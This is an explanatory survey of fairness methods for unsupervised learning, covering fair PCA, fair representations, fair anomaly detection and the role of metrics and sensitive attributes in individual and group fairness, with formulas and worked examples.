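Principal component analysis (PCA) is a standard way to shorten records. If each person has two measurements and is plotted as a point, PCA finds the line closest to all the points and keeps only each person's position along it. The squared distance from a person's point to the line is their *reconstruction error*, which measures how much of their record PCA discards. With more measurements, the analyst chooses a number *d*, and PCA keeps each person's position along *d* directions.

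PCA can lose more information about one group than about another. In *The Price of Fair PCA*, Samadi, Tantipongpipat and colleagues (2018) applied it to face photographs with 1,764 pixels each. The average reconstruction error was higher for women than for men, and at 20 dimensions the gap was up to 10% of the total error. Men greatly outnumber women in the data, but a gap remained when the researchers sampled both sexes equally, so the imbalance alone does not explain it.

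For example, suppose two groups of equal size each have two measurements centred on zero. Group A varies only in the first, with a variance of 4, and group B varies only in the second, with a variance of 1. PCA with one dimension keeps the first measurement because that minimizes the total squared error, so the average squared error is 0 for group A and 1 for group B.

An obvious remedy is to minimise the average error of the worse-off group, as social fairness does in clustering. Samadi and colleagues reject this because one group may be hard to summarise whatever the algorithm does. If group A's error is at least 5 in every direction, the rule does not distinguish between an error of 0 and one of 4.9 for group B. They instead measure a group's *loss*, the amount by which its error exceeds the lowest error it could have if PCA served that group alone. Their objective is

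$$\min_{U:\ \mathrm{rank}(U)\le d}\ \max\left\{\frac{\lVert A-U_A\rVert^2-\lVert A-\hat A\rVert^2}{|A|},\ \frac{\lVert B-U_B\rVert^2-\lVert B-\hat B\rVert^2}{|B|}\right\}$$

*A* and *B* are the tables of the two groups' records, *U* is the *d*-dimensional approximation of all the records, and *Â* and *B̂* are the best *d*-dimensional approximations of each group alone. The double bars with a square mean the sum of the squared entries. The algorithm needs the sensitive attribute to compute both terms, because it must split the records by group. Once it has chosen the directions, it can reduce a new person's record to *d* dimensions without knowing their group. Samadi and colleagues don't fit separate directions for each group because they consider using different models for different populations legally and ethically problematic.

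In the example, the fair line runs at about 27 degrees to the first axis, and both groups have a loss of 0.8, which is 0.2 lower than before for group B and 0.8 higher for group A. Samadi and colleagues prove that with two groups the losses are always equal at the optimum. On the face photographs, the equal loss lay between the losses for men and women under ordinary PCA, so there too one group's loss rose while the other's fell.

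Their algorithm may need one more dimension than the analyst asked for. It first gives each direction a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to *d*, so that computers can solve the problem efficiently. It then adjusts the weights until at most two are fractions. If two fractions remain, they add up to 1, so the solution uses *d* − 1 full directions and two partial ones, or *d* + 1 in all. The larger of the two groups' losses is then no higher than in the best *d*-dimensional solution. With *k* groups, the algorithm needs up to *k* − 1 extra dimensions, and the groups' losses may differ.

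The general-purpose solver behind this method is slow on large data sets. *Fair PCA, One Component at a Time* (2025) presents a method that adds directions one by one and took under three seconds on every data set tested. On COMPAS, a set of records about American defendants, for every number of dimensions below eight, each added direction gave two groups equal losses. An analyst who later keeps only the first three directions still has a fair summary, which the earlier method did not ensure.

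### One objective for PCA and clustering

PCA and k-means have more in common than their descriptions suggest. Both approximate a table of data by combining a few shared patterns, with a set of weights for each person. In PCA the weights can be any numbers, while in k-means each person has a weight of 1 on a single pattern, their cluster centre. Buet-Golfouse and Utyagulov (2022), in *Towards Fair Unsupervised Learning*, use this *generalised low-rank model* to write one fairness objective for many methods. They compute the average cost *z* of each of the *K* groups and minimise

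$$T(z_1,\dots,z_K)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,e^{\alpha z_k}$$

plus any penalty terms the original method has. The weights *w* add up to 1 and can be the groups' shares of the data. The analyst uses α to choose how much the worst-off group counts. For two equal groups with costs of 1 and 3, *T* is close to the average of 2 when α is near zero, 2.43 when α is 1, and 2.93 when α is 10. As α grows further, *T* approaches 3, the higher cost.

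When Buet-Golfouse and Utyagulov tested k-means on census and credit records, a higher α reduced the gap between groups in the training data and raised the average cost. This pattern did not always hold for the 30% of records they had held out, and the strictest setting was not always the best. They recommend choosing α by testing it on held-out data. Their objective compares costs directly, so Samadi and colleagues' objection to comparing raw errors applies to it, though Buet-Golfouse and Utyagulov mention relative costs as a possible extension.

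They also point out that an analyst can treat every person as a separate group. With a large α, the algorithm then minimises the highest individual cost and needs no sensitive attribute. For clustering, this is close to the k-center objective and has the same weakness, because one mistaken record can have the highest cost and pull the patterns towards itself.

### Removing group information

Other group-fair representations are meant to hide which group a person belongs to. In one approach, *adversarial training*, a second model predicts each person's group from the shortened record, and the first model changes the record until the predictions fail. A later system that uses only these records then has little basis for treating groups unequally, even if nobody monitors it.

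This aim differs from equal reconstruction error, as Samadi and colleagues stress. In the two-group example, a representation with two dimensions preserves everybody's record perfectly but also reveals everyone's group, since only members of group A have a nonzero first measurement. Conversely, an algorithm could hide the groups by erasing most of what distinguishes people. An algorithm usually needs group labels for its training data to remove group information, and an auditor usually needs group labels to check for it. *FairNet* (2025), a method for supervised models, uses the labels available for some records to train a small detector that estimates from a network's internal representations whether a person belongs to a minority.

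### Keeping similar people close

An individually fair representation places similar people close together. Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *iFair*, build one from *K* artificial records called prototypes.

1. Measure the weighted distance from a person's record to each prototype.
2. Turn these distances into probabilities that add up to 1, with higher probabilities for nearer prototypes.
3. Replace the record with the average of the prototypes, weighted by these probabilities.

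The algorithm learns the prototypes and the weight of each attribute by minimising

$$L=\lambda\sum_i\lVert x_i-\tilde x_i\rVert^2+\mu\sum_{i,j}\bigl(d(\tilde x_i,\tilde x_j)-d(x_i^*,x_j^*)\bigr)^2$$

where *x*ᵢ is person *i*'s original record, *x̃*ᵢ is the new one, and *x*ᵢ\* is the original without its protected attributes. The first term measures how much information the new records lose. The second measures how far the distances between new records differ from the distances between the original records without protected attributes. The analyst sets the balance with λ and μ.

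Unlike Dwork and colleagues' inequality, the second term penalises distances that are too short as well as too long, so giving everyone the same record would incur a large penalty.

Neither term compares groups, and Lahoti and colleagues do not need to know which sex or ethnicity is at a disadvantage. But the second term still depends on the sensitive attributes, because someone must specify which columns to leave out of *x*\*. They say that domain experts draw up this list in advance, in line with law and policy. The list may be empty, and they write in their conclusion that this stage "does not need access to protected attributes".

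That statement is misleading if the data have a column for sex. Suppose sex is coded as 0 or 1 with a weight of 1, and a man and a woman have identical qualifications. If sex is on the list, their target distance is 0, and the second term penalises any difference between their new records. If the list is empty, their target distance is 1, so the term penalises bringing their records closer together, and the objective preserves the effect of sex that it was meant to remove.

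The first term also covers the protected columns, so it favours new records from which one can recover a person's sex. Proxies such as a postcode stay in both terms unless the experts list them. Lahoti and colleagues would ideally take strong correlations into account, but they think such a list usually cannot cover them.

In practice, their representations hid group membership better than these points might suggest. On all five data sets, a classifier predicted people's groups much less accurately from the new records than from the original records with the protected columns deleted. Replacing each record with a mixture of only 10 to 30 prototypes probably removes many of the details a proxy relies on.

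One of these data sets came from Xing, a German job portal, and contained the top 40 candidates for each of 57 searches. For the search "Brand Strategist", a man with a work experience score of 139 and an education score of 25 ranked fifth, while a woman with scores of 123 and 56 ranked thirtieth. Lahoti and colleagues defined a deserved ranking from work experience, education and profile views, and trained a model to reproduce it. In the table, *consistency* is 1 minus the average difference between a candidate's score and those of their ten nearest neighbours when sex is ignored. FA\*IR is a group-fair ranking method that requires a minimum share of protected candidates at every rank.

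| Method | Agreement with deserved ranking | Consistency | Protected group in top ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original records | 1.00 | 0.93 | 32.5% |
| Records without sex | 1.00 | 0.93 | 32.7% |
| FA\*IR, strictest setting | 0.78 | 0.85 | 48.6% |
| iFair | 0.57 | 1.00 | 31.1% |

Deleting the column for sex changed almost nothing, as expected when the deserved ranking does not depend on sex. FA\*IR brought more protected candidates into the top ten but made the scores of similar candidates less alike. iFair made those scores almost identical but greatly reduced accuracy. Its agreement of 0.57 means that only about 79 of every 100 pairs of candidates were in the deserved order. When Lahoti and colleagues tuned iFair for consistency alone on three classification tasks, the classifiers were barely better than chance.

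### Asking people who deserves equal treatment

iFair uses the recorded attributes to decide who is similar, and these may already reflect unequal chances. Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, ask people for judgements instead. They argue that an expert can rarely put a number on how similar two candidates are, but can often tell whether both are equally deserving. They link each equally deserving pair in a *fairness graph*. The algorithm then learns shorter records that keep each person near the people whose data resemble theirs, and also keep linked people near each other.

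The graph needs judgements about only a sample of the people in the training data, and none about new people. If experts judge pairs directly, the graph does not need sensitive attributes either. But comparisons across groups can be difficult. For example, programming languages researchers typically have fewer citations than equally successful machine learning researchers, and a recruiter may not know how to compare them.

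For such cases, Lahoti and colleagues rank each group separately and link people from different groups who fall in the same band, such as the top 10% of each. This requires knowing everyone's group and assumes that the top 10% of one group deserve the same treatment as the top 10% of the other. The algorithm then works only with pairs of people, but the links between them depend on an assumption about groups that is much like statistical parity.

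People in a social network or users of a shop form a different kind of graph, whose links record contacts or purchases. InFoRM, an early individual fairness method for such data, measures how differently a model represents similar people. Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues (2025), in *FairExpand*, restate its measure as

$$\mathrm{Bias}(\hat Y,S)=\sum_{i,j}S_{ij}\,\lVert\hat y_i-\hat y_j\rVert^2$$

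where *S*ᵢⱼ is the similarity of two people and *ŷ*ᵢ is the representation of person *i*. If two representations are 2 apart, the pair adds 3.6 to the sum at a similarity of 0.9 but only 0.4 at a similarity of 0.1. No sensitive attribute appears in the formula, though one may have influenced the similarities. Like the rule of Dwork and colleagues, the measure needs a second objective beside it, because identical representations for everyone satisfy it.

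The formula also assumes that someone knows how similar every pair is. A network of a million people has about 500 billion pairs, and experts can judge only a tiny fraction of them. Salganik and colleagues start with a short list of known similarities, train a model to respect them, and use its representations to predict which other pairs are similar. They add the most probable pairs to the list and repeat. These pairs tend to involve people already on the list, so the researchers also add some pairs at random to reach the rest of the network.

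On six graphs, the method improved individual fairness while keeping classification accuracy high. Its use of random pairs is questionable because nothing ensures that two people picked at random deserve similar treatment. For a person outside the original sample, similar treatment may therefore depend on the algorithm's estimate of who is similar to them.

### Why detectors flag small groups more often

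Anomaly detectors flag records that are rare or hard to summarise, and the records of a small group are often both. Many detectors use an *autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses and then reconstructs each record, and take the reconstruction error as the anomaly score. Training minimises the total error, so the network learns the patterns of a large group better than those of a small one, much as PCA may. In the simulations in *FairOD* (Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu, 2020), the smaller group's scores and relative flag rate rose as the difference in group size grew.

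Proxies make this worse. Even if the data do not record ethnicity, members of a minority may stand out by where they live, what they earn and which jobs they do. Each such feature makes the detector more likely to treat them as unusual.

The *local outlier factor* works differently but can have the same effect. It compares the density of records around a person with the density around their nearest neighbours. The density around a record is 1 divided by its average distance to its nearest neighbours. Suppose that otherwise similar records are 1 apart within a sex and 2 apart between the sexes, and that a data set is 75% male. An unusual man may have four men and one woman as his nearest neighbours, at an average distance of 1.2. An equally unusual woman may have two women and three men, at an average distance of 1.6. If the density around all these neighbours is 1, and we ignore a smoothing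 step in the full formula, the man's factor is 1.2 and the woman's is 1.6, so she is rated more anomalous only because there are fewer women nearby.

An anomaly detector can also miss unusual cases in a small group. Deepak P and Abraham, who describe the 75% case, imagine a health agency that designs its distance measure so that men and women mix well but overlooks a sexual minority. The measure may place that group's records close together, and the detector then misses people in this dense area whose health really is unusual.

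The choice of detector also affects fairness. *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection* (2024) compared two detectors on face images. One modelled a single kind of normal face, while the other, an autoencoder, could represent several. The first was more unfair, because a face typical of a small group may be far from the overall centre.

### Equalising flag rates

The usual group-fair rule for this task is *parity of flag rates*. If *O* = 1 means that the detector flags a person, the rule for groups *a* and *b* is

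$$P(O=1\mid a)=P(O=1\mid b)$$

Exact equality is rarely possible, so Zhang and Davidson (2020), in *Towards Fair Deep Anomaly Detection*, divide the lower flag rate by the higher and require a ratio of at least 80%. They also compare the groups' full score distributions. Two detectors may have the same flag rates at one threshold, but one of them may rank nearly all the unflagged men above nearly all the unflagged women. This matters if the organisation later decides to investigate more people.

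Parity alone is a weak requirement, because flagging people at random satisfies it. A detector could also find real fraud in one group and pick people at random in the other, a fault that Shekhar and colleagues call "laziness". Their method, FairOD, therefore combines three terms:

$$\mathcal L=\alpha\sum_i\lVert x_i-G(x_i)\rVert^2+(1-\alpha)\,\lvert\mathrm{corr}(s,g)\rvert+\gamma\sum_{v\in\{a,b\}}(1-\mathrm{NDCG}_v)$$

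*G*(*x*ᵢ) is the autoencoder's reconstruction of record *x*ᵢ, *s* is the scores, and *g* is group membership. The first term is the ordinary autoencoder loss. The second penalises any correlation between scores and group membership. The third uses NDCG, a standard measure of ranking quality, to keep the ranking within each group close to the one an ordinary detector gives, especially near the top.

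The second and third terms use the sensitive attribute only during training, so the finished detector scores a new person from their record alone. An organisation could achieve exact parity more simply by ranking each group separately and flagging the same percentage of each. But it would then be using people's group membership to decide whom to flag, which is unlawful in some fields. Shekhar and colleagues raise the same objection to Deepak P and Abraham's method.

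FairOD was tested on data in which one group was about four times as large as the other. The table shows the percentage of each group that each detector flagged. The last column gives the probability that a real outlier in the smaller group scores higher than an ordinary record from that group, where 0.5 is chance.

| Data (smaller group) | Ordinary detector | FairOD | Detection in smaller group, before and after |
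| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated records | 2.6% and 12.8% | 5.0% and 5.0% | 0.92, 0.96 |
| Tweets (African-American dialect) | 3.7% and 10.2% | 4.9% and 5.3% | 0.55, 0.57 |
| US census (women) | 3.6% and 4.3% | 5.0% and 5.1% | 0.64, 0.64 |
| Credit card clients (aged 25 or under) | 4.5% and 6.4% | 4.7% and 6.6% | 0.75, 0.75 |

FairOD nearly removed the large gap on tweets without making detection worse. It had almost no effect on the credit data, where the ratio of the two rates stayed at about 70%, below the 80% limit. A low correlation over all scores does not guarantee equal rates among the few highest scores.

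The tests also favour parity because Shekhar and colleagues sampled the data so that 5% of the records in each group were real outliers, which makes equal flag rates compatible with perfect detection. If 2% of one group and 6% of the other had committed fraud, flagging 4% of each would mean accusing innocent people in the first and missing guilty people in the second. On tweets, neither detector was much better than chance at finding abuse. FairOD mostly spread mistaken flags more evenly, which is an improvement for speakers of African-American dialect but a poor reason to use the detector at all.

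Removing group information before detection can make detection worse. On the simulated records, an adversarial method brought the flag rates to 5.2% and 4.0%, but detection in the smaller group fell from 0.92 to 0.56. The algorithm removes group information without taking into account which information is needed for detection.

Deepak P and Abraham correct the local outlier factor by shortening distances for people whose neighbours mostly belong to other groups. If the ordinary method flags too few people from a small group, the correction lengthens the distances. This works for several attributes at once. Separate quotas for each combination would fail, because 200 nationalities and 10 ethnicities give 2,000 combinations, which may be more than the number of people an agency can investigate. On 48,842 US census records, a mild correction for marital status, race, sex and nationality replaced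 about 28 of the 500 flagged people. It reduced the difference between groups' shares of the flagged people and their shares of the whole dataset by about a third.

*Fair Anomaly Detection For Imbalanced Groups* (2024) observes that earlier fair detectors tend to represent a group poorly when it is much smaller than the rest, even though such imbalance is what made fairness rules necessary.

### Individual fairness for people who are unlike others

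Anomaly detection can satisfy individual fairness even though its purpose is to single people out. The rule of Dwork and colleagues restricts only how differently a system treats *similar* people, so someone who is far from everybody else can have a very different score without violating it.

Some scores even satisfy the rule automatically. Take the neighbourhood radius as an anomaly score, for example. If Ana lives 1 km from Ben and his radius is 10 km, a ball of 11 km around Ana contains the whole of Ben's ball, so her radius is at most 11 km. For any two people *i* and *j*, therefore,

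$$|NR(i)-NR(j)|\le d(i,j)$$

The local outlier factor has no such guarantee. It is a ratio of densities, so dividing every distance by 1,000 doesn't change it. Two people with different scores would keep those scores even though they had become 1,000 times more similar.

An auditor can check any score for individual fairness. *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* (2025) gives two measures, which it applies to a model's predictions. One is the largest ratio, over all pairs of people, of the difference in their results to the distance between them, so it can depend entirely on a single pair. The other is the average difference between a person's result and those of similar people, weighted by similarity, which can hide a few very bad cases.

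Even a fair score becomes a problem when a cutoff turns it into a decision. A detector that flags everyone with a radius above 15 km may flag Ana at 15.1 km and ignore Ben at 14.9 km, although they live 200 metres apart. As in clustering, randomising the decision can soften the cutoff. If the probability of a flag rose steadily from 0% at a radius of 10 km to 100% at 20 km, people who live 1 km apart would differ by at most 10 percentage points. Random flagging may be acceptable for routine tax audits but is harder to defend for police stops. An organisation could instead use graduated responses, for example by sending a letter first.

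Other researchers define individual fairness in terms of the sensitive attributes themselves. According to *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Trivedi and Tan, 2025), a system violates individual fairness if two inputs that differ only in protected attributes, such as race or gender, get significantly different outcomes. An auditor could apply this test to anomaly scores by changing a person's recorded sex and recomputing the score. The test requires a list of protected attributes, and a detector that never receives them passes automatically. The ordinary detector in the FairOD tests would pass because it did not receive the group, yet it flagged tweets in African-American dialect nearly three times as often as other tweets.

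Counterfactual fairness is a stricter version of this test. It requires that a person's score would have been the same if they had belonged to the other group, even if their job or postcode, for example, would have been different as a result. *Achieving Counterfactual Fairness for Anomaly Detection* (2023) applies it to individual records, and *Enhancing Fairness in Autoencoders for Node-Level Graph Anomaly Detection* (2025) applies it to networks, where the anomalies may be fake accounts or fraudulent payments. Although the rule concerns one person at a time, the analyst has to name the sensitive attribute and estimate how it affects the rest of the record.

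A similarity rule avoids this but gives little protection to a small group. In the earlier example of 30 job applicants with similar foreign qualifications, each applicant's neighbourhood radius must extend beyond the group. If the radius is the anomaly score, all 30 have nearly equal scores, which may be high. The detector therefore treats similar people alike, but it may flag all of them. Whether this is unfair depends on whether the distance should count a foreign qualification as a difference.

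## Why individual fairness can leave sensitive attributes out, and what it needs instead

Average-distance fairness, neighbourhood fairness and proportional fairness are conditions on the distances between people, so an analyst can check them without knowing anyone's sex, ethnicity or religion. But someone has to decide how to measure those distances, and that decision can let a sensitive attribute affect the result even when the fairness conditions don't mention it.

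### The relabelling argument

Let *d* be the distances between all pairs of people, *C* a clustering, and *g* a list of everyone's groups. A fairness rule *F* takes these three inputs and returns "fair" or "unfair". Call the rule *distance-only* if, for any two lists *g* and *g*′,

$$F(d,C,g)=F(d,C,g')$$

Average-distance fairness can leave sensitive attributes out because its inequality contains only distances and cluster sizes, so changing someone's recorded sex changes neither side. Neighbourhood fairness can do so because the neighbourhood radius depends on how many people are within a given distance, not on who they are. Proportional fairness can too, because any *n*/*k* people may object, regardless of what they have in common.

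A proportional representation constraint does not have this property. Suppose 50 women and 50 men form two clusters of 50, with 25 women in each, and the rule requires women to make up between 40% and 60% of every cluster. If we reassign the gender labels so that all 50 women are in one cluster, the clustering breaks the rule, even though nobody has changed cluster and no distance has changed.

The argument requires the distances to stay the same when the sex labels change. If the analyst computes the distances from records that include sex, they change with the labels, and a fair clustering may become unfair. The equation describes only the fairness rule, and a procedure that uses the rule may still depend on sex.

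The same equation shows why a rule that uses only distances cannot guarantee group proportions. Any clustering with at least two clusters that meets such a rule would still meet it if everyone in one cluster were labeled a woman and everyone else a man. How far the real clusters separate men from women depends on how closely sex is related to the distances.

### What an organisation gains

Kellerhals and Peters observe that some fairness rules for clustering use demographic information and others do not. An organisation that does without it avoids some difficult decisions, such as which attributes to protect, how to define the categories for each (where to place people of mixed ethnicity, for example), and what bounds to set for every group. The neighbourhood radius is calculated from the distances, the number of people and the number of centres.

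Distance-only rules also cover people who aren't in any listed group. Carers returning to work, former prisoners and speakers of a regional dialect may face prejudice, but few data sets record them as groups. And an organisation can apply the rules when people have declined to give their ethnicity or religion, or when the law restricts collecting that information.

A person can also prove a violation with little information. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* that it is central to individual fairness that any violation should be provable with finite evidence. Under the rule of Dwork and colleagues, two people and their chances of each outcome are enough. A difference between two groups' acceptance rates is harder to prove, because the rates are averages over a whole population and a few cases give only a rough estimate of them.

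### Four applicants and two metrics

Suppose an employer wants to sort four job applications into two clusters, using a skill score and the length of any career gap.

| Applicant | Skill | Career gap (years) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, a man | 5 | 0 |
| B, a woman | 5 | 5 |
| C, a man | 2 | 0 |
| D, a woman | 2 | 5 |

Under straight-line (Euclidean) distance, each applicant is 3 from the other applicant of the same sex, 5 from the one with the same skill, and about 5.8 from the remaining one. Average-distance fairness requires each applicant to be at least as close, on average, to the members of their own cluster as to those of the other.

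- With A and C in one cluster and B and D in the other, everyone is 3 from their own cluster and on average 5.4 from the other. This is fair.
- With A and B against C and D, everyone is 5 from their own cluster and on average 4.4 from the other.
- With A and D against B and C, everyone is 5.8 from their own cluster and on average 4 from the other.
- If one applicant is alone, the other applicant of the same sex is 3 from that person and on average 5.4 from their own cluster.

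The only fair clustering therefore puts the men against the women.

Now suppose the employer decides career gaps are irrelevant to the job and gives them no weight. A and B are then at distance 0 from each other, as are C and D, and everyone is at distance 3 from each member of the other pair. The only fair clustering puts A and B in one cluster and C and D in the other. Separating the men from the women would leave everyone at an average distance of 3 from the rest of their own cluster but only 1.5 from the other cluster.

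The rule does not use sex in either case, so the employer's data need no column for it. The career gap is a *proxy*, a feature that carries information about a sensitive attribute. Whether the rule requires clusters divided by sex or by skill depends only on the weight given to the career gap.

To see where the result changes, multiply every career gap by a weight *w* before computing distances, so that A and B are 5*w* apart. The two clusterings are fair under these conditions:

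$$\text{by sex:}\quad 3\le\tfrac12\left(5w+\sqrt{9+25w^2}\right)\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad w\ge 0.45$$

$$\text{by skill:}\quad 5w\le\tfrac12\left(3+\sqrt{9+25w^2}\right)\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad w\le 0.8$$

When the weight is between 0.45 and 0.8, both clusterings are fair, and the rule provides no basis for choosing between them. An analyst can cross these limits without thinking about sex. For example, recording the gaps in decades instead of years has the same effect as a weight of 0.1, which changes the only fair clustering from one that separates men from women to one that separates skilled from less skilled people.

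Kleindessner and colleagues allow any distance function that is symmetric and gives each person a distance of 0 from themselves. They note that if all distances are zero, every clustering is fair. An employer could also make any clustering count as fair after the fact by setting the distance to 0 within each cluster and 1 between clusters. So the rule protects people only if the distance function is well justified independently of the result someone wants.

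### The case against blindness

Dwork and colleagues argue against trying to avoid this problem by removing sensitive attributes and obvious proxies from the data, an approach they call "fairness through blindness." Their paper's title, *Fairness Through Awareness*, refers to a metric that reflects how similar people really are for the task. Such a metric may have to use group membership.

In one of their examples, a minority steers its most talented students towards science and engineering and its less talented ones towards finance, while the majority does the reverse. Suppose both groups have 100 applicants, 50 in each field. Half the applicants in each field are then talented, so an employer can't judge talent from field of study alone, but could identify every talented applicant by also knowing their group. An employer who ignores the groups and shortlists all the finance graduates takes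 50 people from each group, which satisfies statistical parity, but the 50 from the minority are its less talented applicants.

A good metric for this task would put the minority's engineers close to the majority's finance graduates. A metric that uses only the field of study cannot do this. It would put all the finance graduates close together. An algorithm might then group them in one cluster with one representative, who would suit only half of them.

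Deleting an attribute also may not hide it. Dwork and colleagues cite a Facebook study that used the sexual preferences of a man's male friends to predict whether he was interested in men. Deleting his own answers about his sexual preferences would almost certainly not hide them. Months of browsing or shopping history may contain similar *redundant encodings* of ethnicity or religion that neither the user nor the company knows about. Redlining uses the postcode as a redundant encoding to refuse financial services to whole neighbourhoods because their residents are poor or not white.

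A well-chosen metric can do more than deleting sensitive attributes because it also limits how a system uses every other feature. If two people differ only in their postcodes and the metric puts them at distance zero, the rule of Dwork and colleagues requires the system to give both equal chances. The postcode can then stay in the data without affecting how the system treats them, but someone must first recognise that it should not count.

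Dwork and colleagues also consider adjusting the metric for groups that have had unequal access to resources. The strongest members of the disadvantaged group would then count as similar to the strongest members of the other group, even if their recorded achievements differ. Some American colleges already do something like this by adding points to the test scores of disadvantaged applicants. The fairness rule stays the same and contains no term for groups, but computing the adjusted distances requires knowing each applicant's group.

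### Who judges similarity

Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, argues that people cannot use a metric to find out what is fair, because they have to settle much of that question before they can build the metric. He compares two universities that both use race to decide which applicants are similar. One favours white applicants because racism on campus and in the job market makes them more likely to succeed. The other treats a white applicant with a test score of 1400 as similar to a black applicant with 1250, because the test may be biased and black students have less access to preparation for it. Both universities can satisfy Dwork and colleagues' inequality with a suitable metric, so only a moral judgement about the use of race distinguishes them.

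The same problem arises with the four applicants. Whether a five-year career gap makes two people different depends partly on facts, such as how quickly knowledge becomes outdated in the job, and partly on whether an employer may fairly hold time spent raising children against an applicant. Average-distance fairness provides no way to settle either question.

A common proposal is to ask people which cases are similar and have an algorithm learn the metric from their answers. Christina Ilvento proposes building the metric from the judgements of human arbiters, and Debarghya Mukherjee and colleagues use human feedback and hand-picked groups of similar examples. The hope is that people can recognise similar cases even if they cannot state a theory of fairness. The fairness graphs of Lahoti and colleagues depend on the same idea.

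Fleisher objects that human judgements can share a bias. Suppose 100 arbiters rate the difference between A and B. Each makes random errors, and all of them overrate the effect of the career gap by two points. Averaging their ratings nearly removes the random errors but does not reduce the shared two-point error. Fleisher found that researchers had considered whether arbiters can answer such hard questions and what to do when they disagree, but he knew of no work on implicit bias, which is prejudice a person is unaware of having. Some philosophers and psychologists think research on implicit bias actually measures prejudice that people hide. Fleisher points out that hidden prejudice would distort a metric just as much.

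One reply is to make the metric public, as Dwork and colleagues want, so that a civil rights organisation, for example, could propose a better one. Dwork and colleagues also suggest that algorithms could learn distances within each group from data, and that people who know the field should supply the comparisons between groups. One method would build a metric for the majority first and then match each minority member to a comparable majority member. This would limit human judgement to the comparisons that need it most, although those are also the most exposed to prejudice.

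Asking experts is expensive, so Dwork and colleagues pose the question of how many comparisons are needed to get close to the right metric, *d*\*. They measure closeness by the *distortion*, the largest factor by which any distance is wrong. If the distortion is at most *C*, then for any two people *x* and *y*

$$\tfrac{1}{C}\,d^*(x,y)\ \le\ d(x,y)\ \le\ C\,d^*(x,y)$$

A distortion of 2 means that every distance is between half and twice its correct value. That may not be accurate enough for clustering. In the four-applicant example, raising the weight of the career gap from 0.44 to 0.82 increases distances by a factor of at most 1.9, but the only fair clustering then divides the applicants by sex instead of skill.

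Fleisher proposes using individual fairness together with group statistics, which can reveal a bias that appears only in aggregate. He does not want to abandon metrics, and he grants that prejudice can affect group criteria too. His remedy seems right for clustering. A count by sex would immediately reveal the problem with the clusters of men and women, which nobody would notice from A's distances alone.

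Fleisher also doubts that a single number can always express similarity, because some values have no common measure. Suppose a committee cannot choose between a brilliant researcher and a brilliant teacher. If the two were equally good, a slight improvement in the researcher's record would decide between them, but often it does not. A clustering algorithm still requires a number, so in such cases the analyst must make a choice that even careful measurement could not settle.

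### Separate features for fairness

The best distance for clustering may not be the right one for judging fairness. Anderson and colleagues already allow a separate measure for fairness in their rule about similar odds. Kar, Kosan and colleagues (2021) base a rule on this separation in *Feature-Based Individual Fairness in k-Clustering*. They object that neighbourhood fairness guarantees a nearby centre but does not ensure that similar people share a cluster.

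Their rule uses two sets of features, which need not overlap. The clustering features determine the clustering cost. The fairness features determine the similarity between people *u* and *v*, which is

$$s(u,v)=e^{-d'(u,v)}$$

where *d*′ is the distance between their fairness features. The similarity is 1 for identical people and approaches 0 as they become more different. Two people count as similar if *s* exceeds a threshold γ, and each person *v* must share a cluster with at least *m*ᵥ similar people. The analyst chooses γ and *m*ᵥ.

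This lets an employer cluster applications by whatever is useful and debate separately who counts as similar. For the four applicants, suppose skill is the only fairness feature and everyone must share a cluster with at least one similar person. The only way to form two clusters is then to put A with B and C with D, regardless of how much weight the career gap gets.

The choice of fairness features can also have the opposite effect. Kar and colleagues give the example of an advertising network that clusters users by their behaviour, with race and gender as the fairness features. If the employer uses sex as a fairness feature, A must be grouped with C and B with D, so the only way to form two clusters is to separate the men from the women. The rule sets a minimum number of similar companions but no maximum, so complete segregation satisfies it. This may suit someone who wants to avoid being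 the only woman in a cluster, but it does not prevent a recruiter from rejecting all the women together. Although the rule is about individuals, it uses race and gender as directly as a group rule does.

Meeting the rule while keeping the clustering objective low is also hard. Putting everyone in a single cluster meets the rule if everyone has enough similar people in the data. Kar and colleagues prove that even with two possible centres, deciding whether any fair clustering has a lower objective than the single cluster is NP-complete. Given a set of centres, their randomised algorithm keeps the objective close to the minimum but guarantees each person only slightly less than *m*ᵥ/*k* similar companions, and only if *m*ᵥ is large. With ten clusters, someone entitled to 1,000 similar companions might get fewer than 100. In tests, however, over 95% of people on average had the full number.

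### Absent from the definition, the metric or the audit

A claim that a method "does not use sensitive attributes" can therefore mean different things.

| The attribute is absent from | Meaning | What can still happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The definition | The rule has no term for groups | The distances may depend on the attribute |
| The metric | Nobody computes distances from the attribute | A proxy may have much the same effect |
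| The audit | Nobody compares results between groups | The clusters may separate groups without anyone noticing |

The definition of average-distance fairness never uses the sensitive attribute. A metric adjusted for disadvantage does use it to compute distances, and iFair needs a list of protected columns to construct its target distances. In the four-applicant example, neither the definition nor the metric uses sex, but someone has to know each applicant's sex to discover that the clusters separate men from women.

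Different organisations can hold these pieces of information. Dwork and colleagues point out that one can certify a classifier as fair, or detect that it is unfair, using data that the classifier does not have. For example, an employer could cluster applications without recording ethnicity, and an equality body that holds the ethnic data could check the result. Omitting the attribute from the algorithm is therefore no reason to omit it from the audit.

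### Group fairness when labels are missing

Organisations without reliable group labels can still pursue group fairness. *A Survey on Fairness Without Demographics* (Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji, 2024) distinguishes four situations: the labels are missing altogether, they contain errors, they are private, or the organisation has only proxies for them.

When group labels are missing, most methods try to improve results for whichever unknown group does worst, often by looking at where a model makes errors. Clustering has no correct answers against which to measure such errors. The closest equivalent is to reduce the distances of the people farthest from their centres, which the k-center objective already does without group labels. When group labels are private, a trusted party can make them available through a mechanism that limits what anyone can learn about a particular person.

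For clustering, Esmaeili, Brubach and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Fair Clustering*, assume that the analyst knows only the probability that each person belongs to each group. Their algorithms control the *expected* number of group members in every cluster. If *p*ⱼʰ is the probability that person *j* belongs to group *h*, the usual bounds become

$$l_h\,|C_i|\ \le\ \sum_{j\in C_i}p_j^h\ \le\ u_h\,|C_i|$$

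The method comes with approximation guarantees, and a variant handles groups that have an order, as age bands do.

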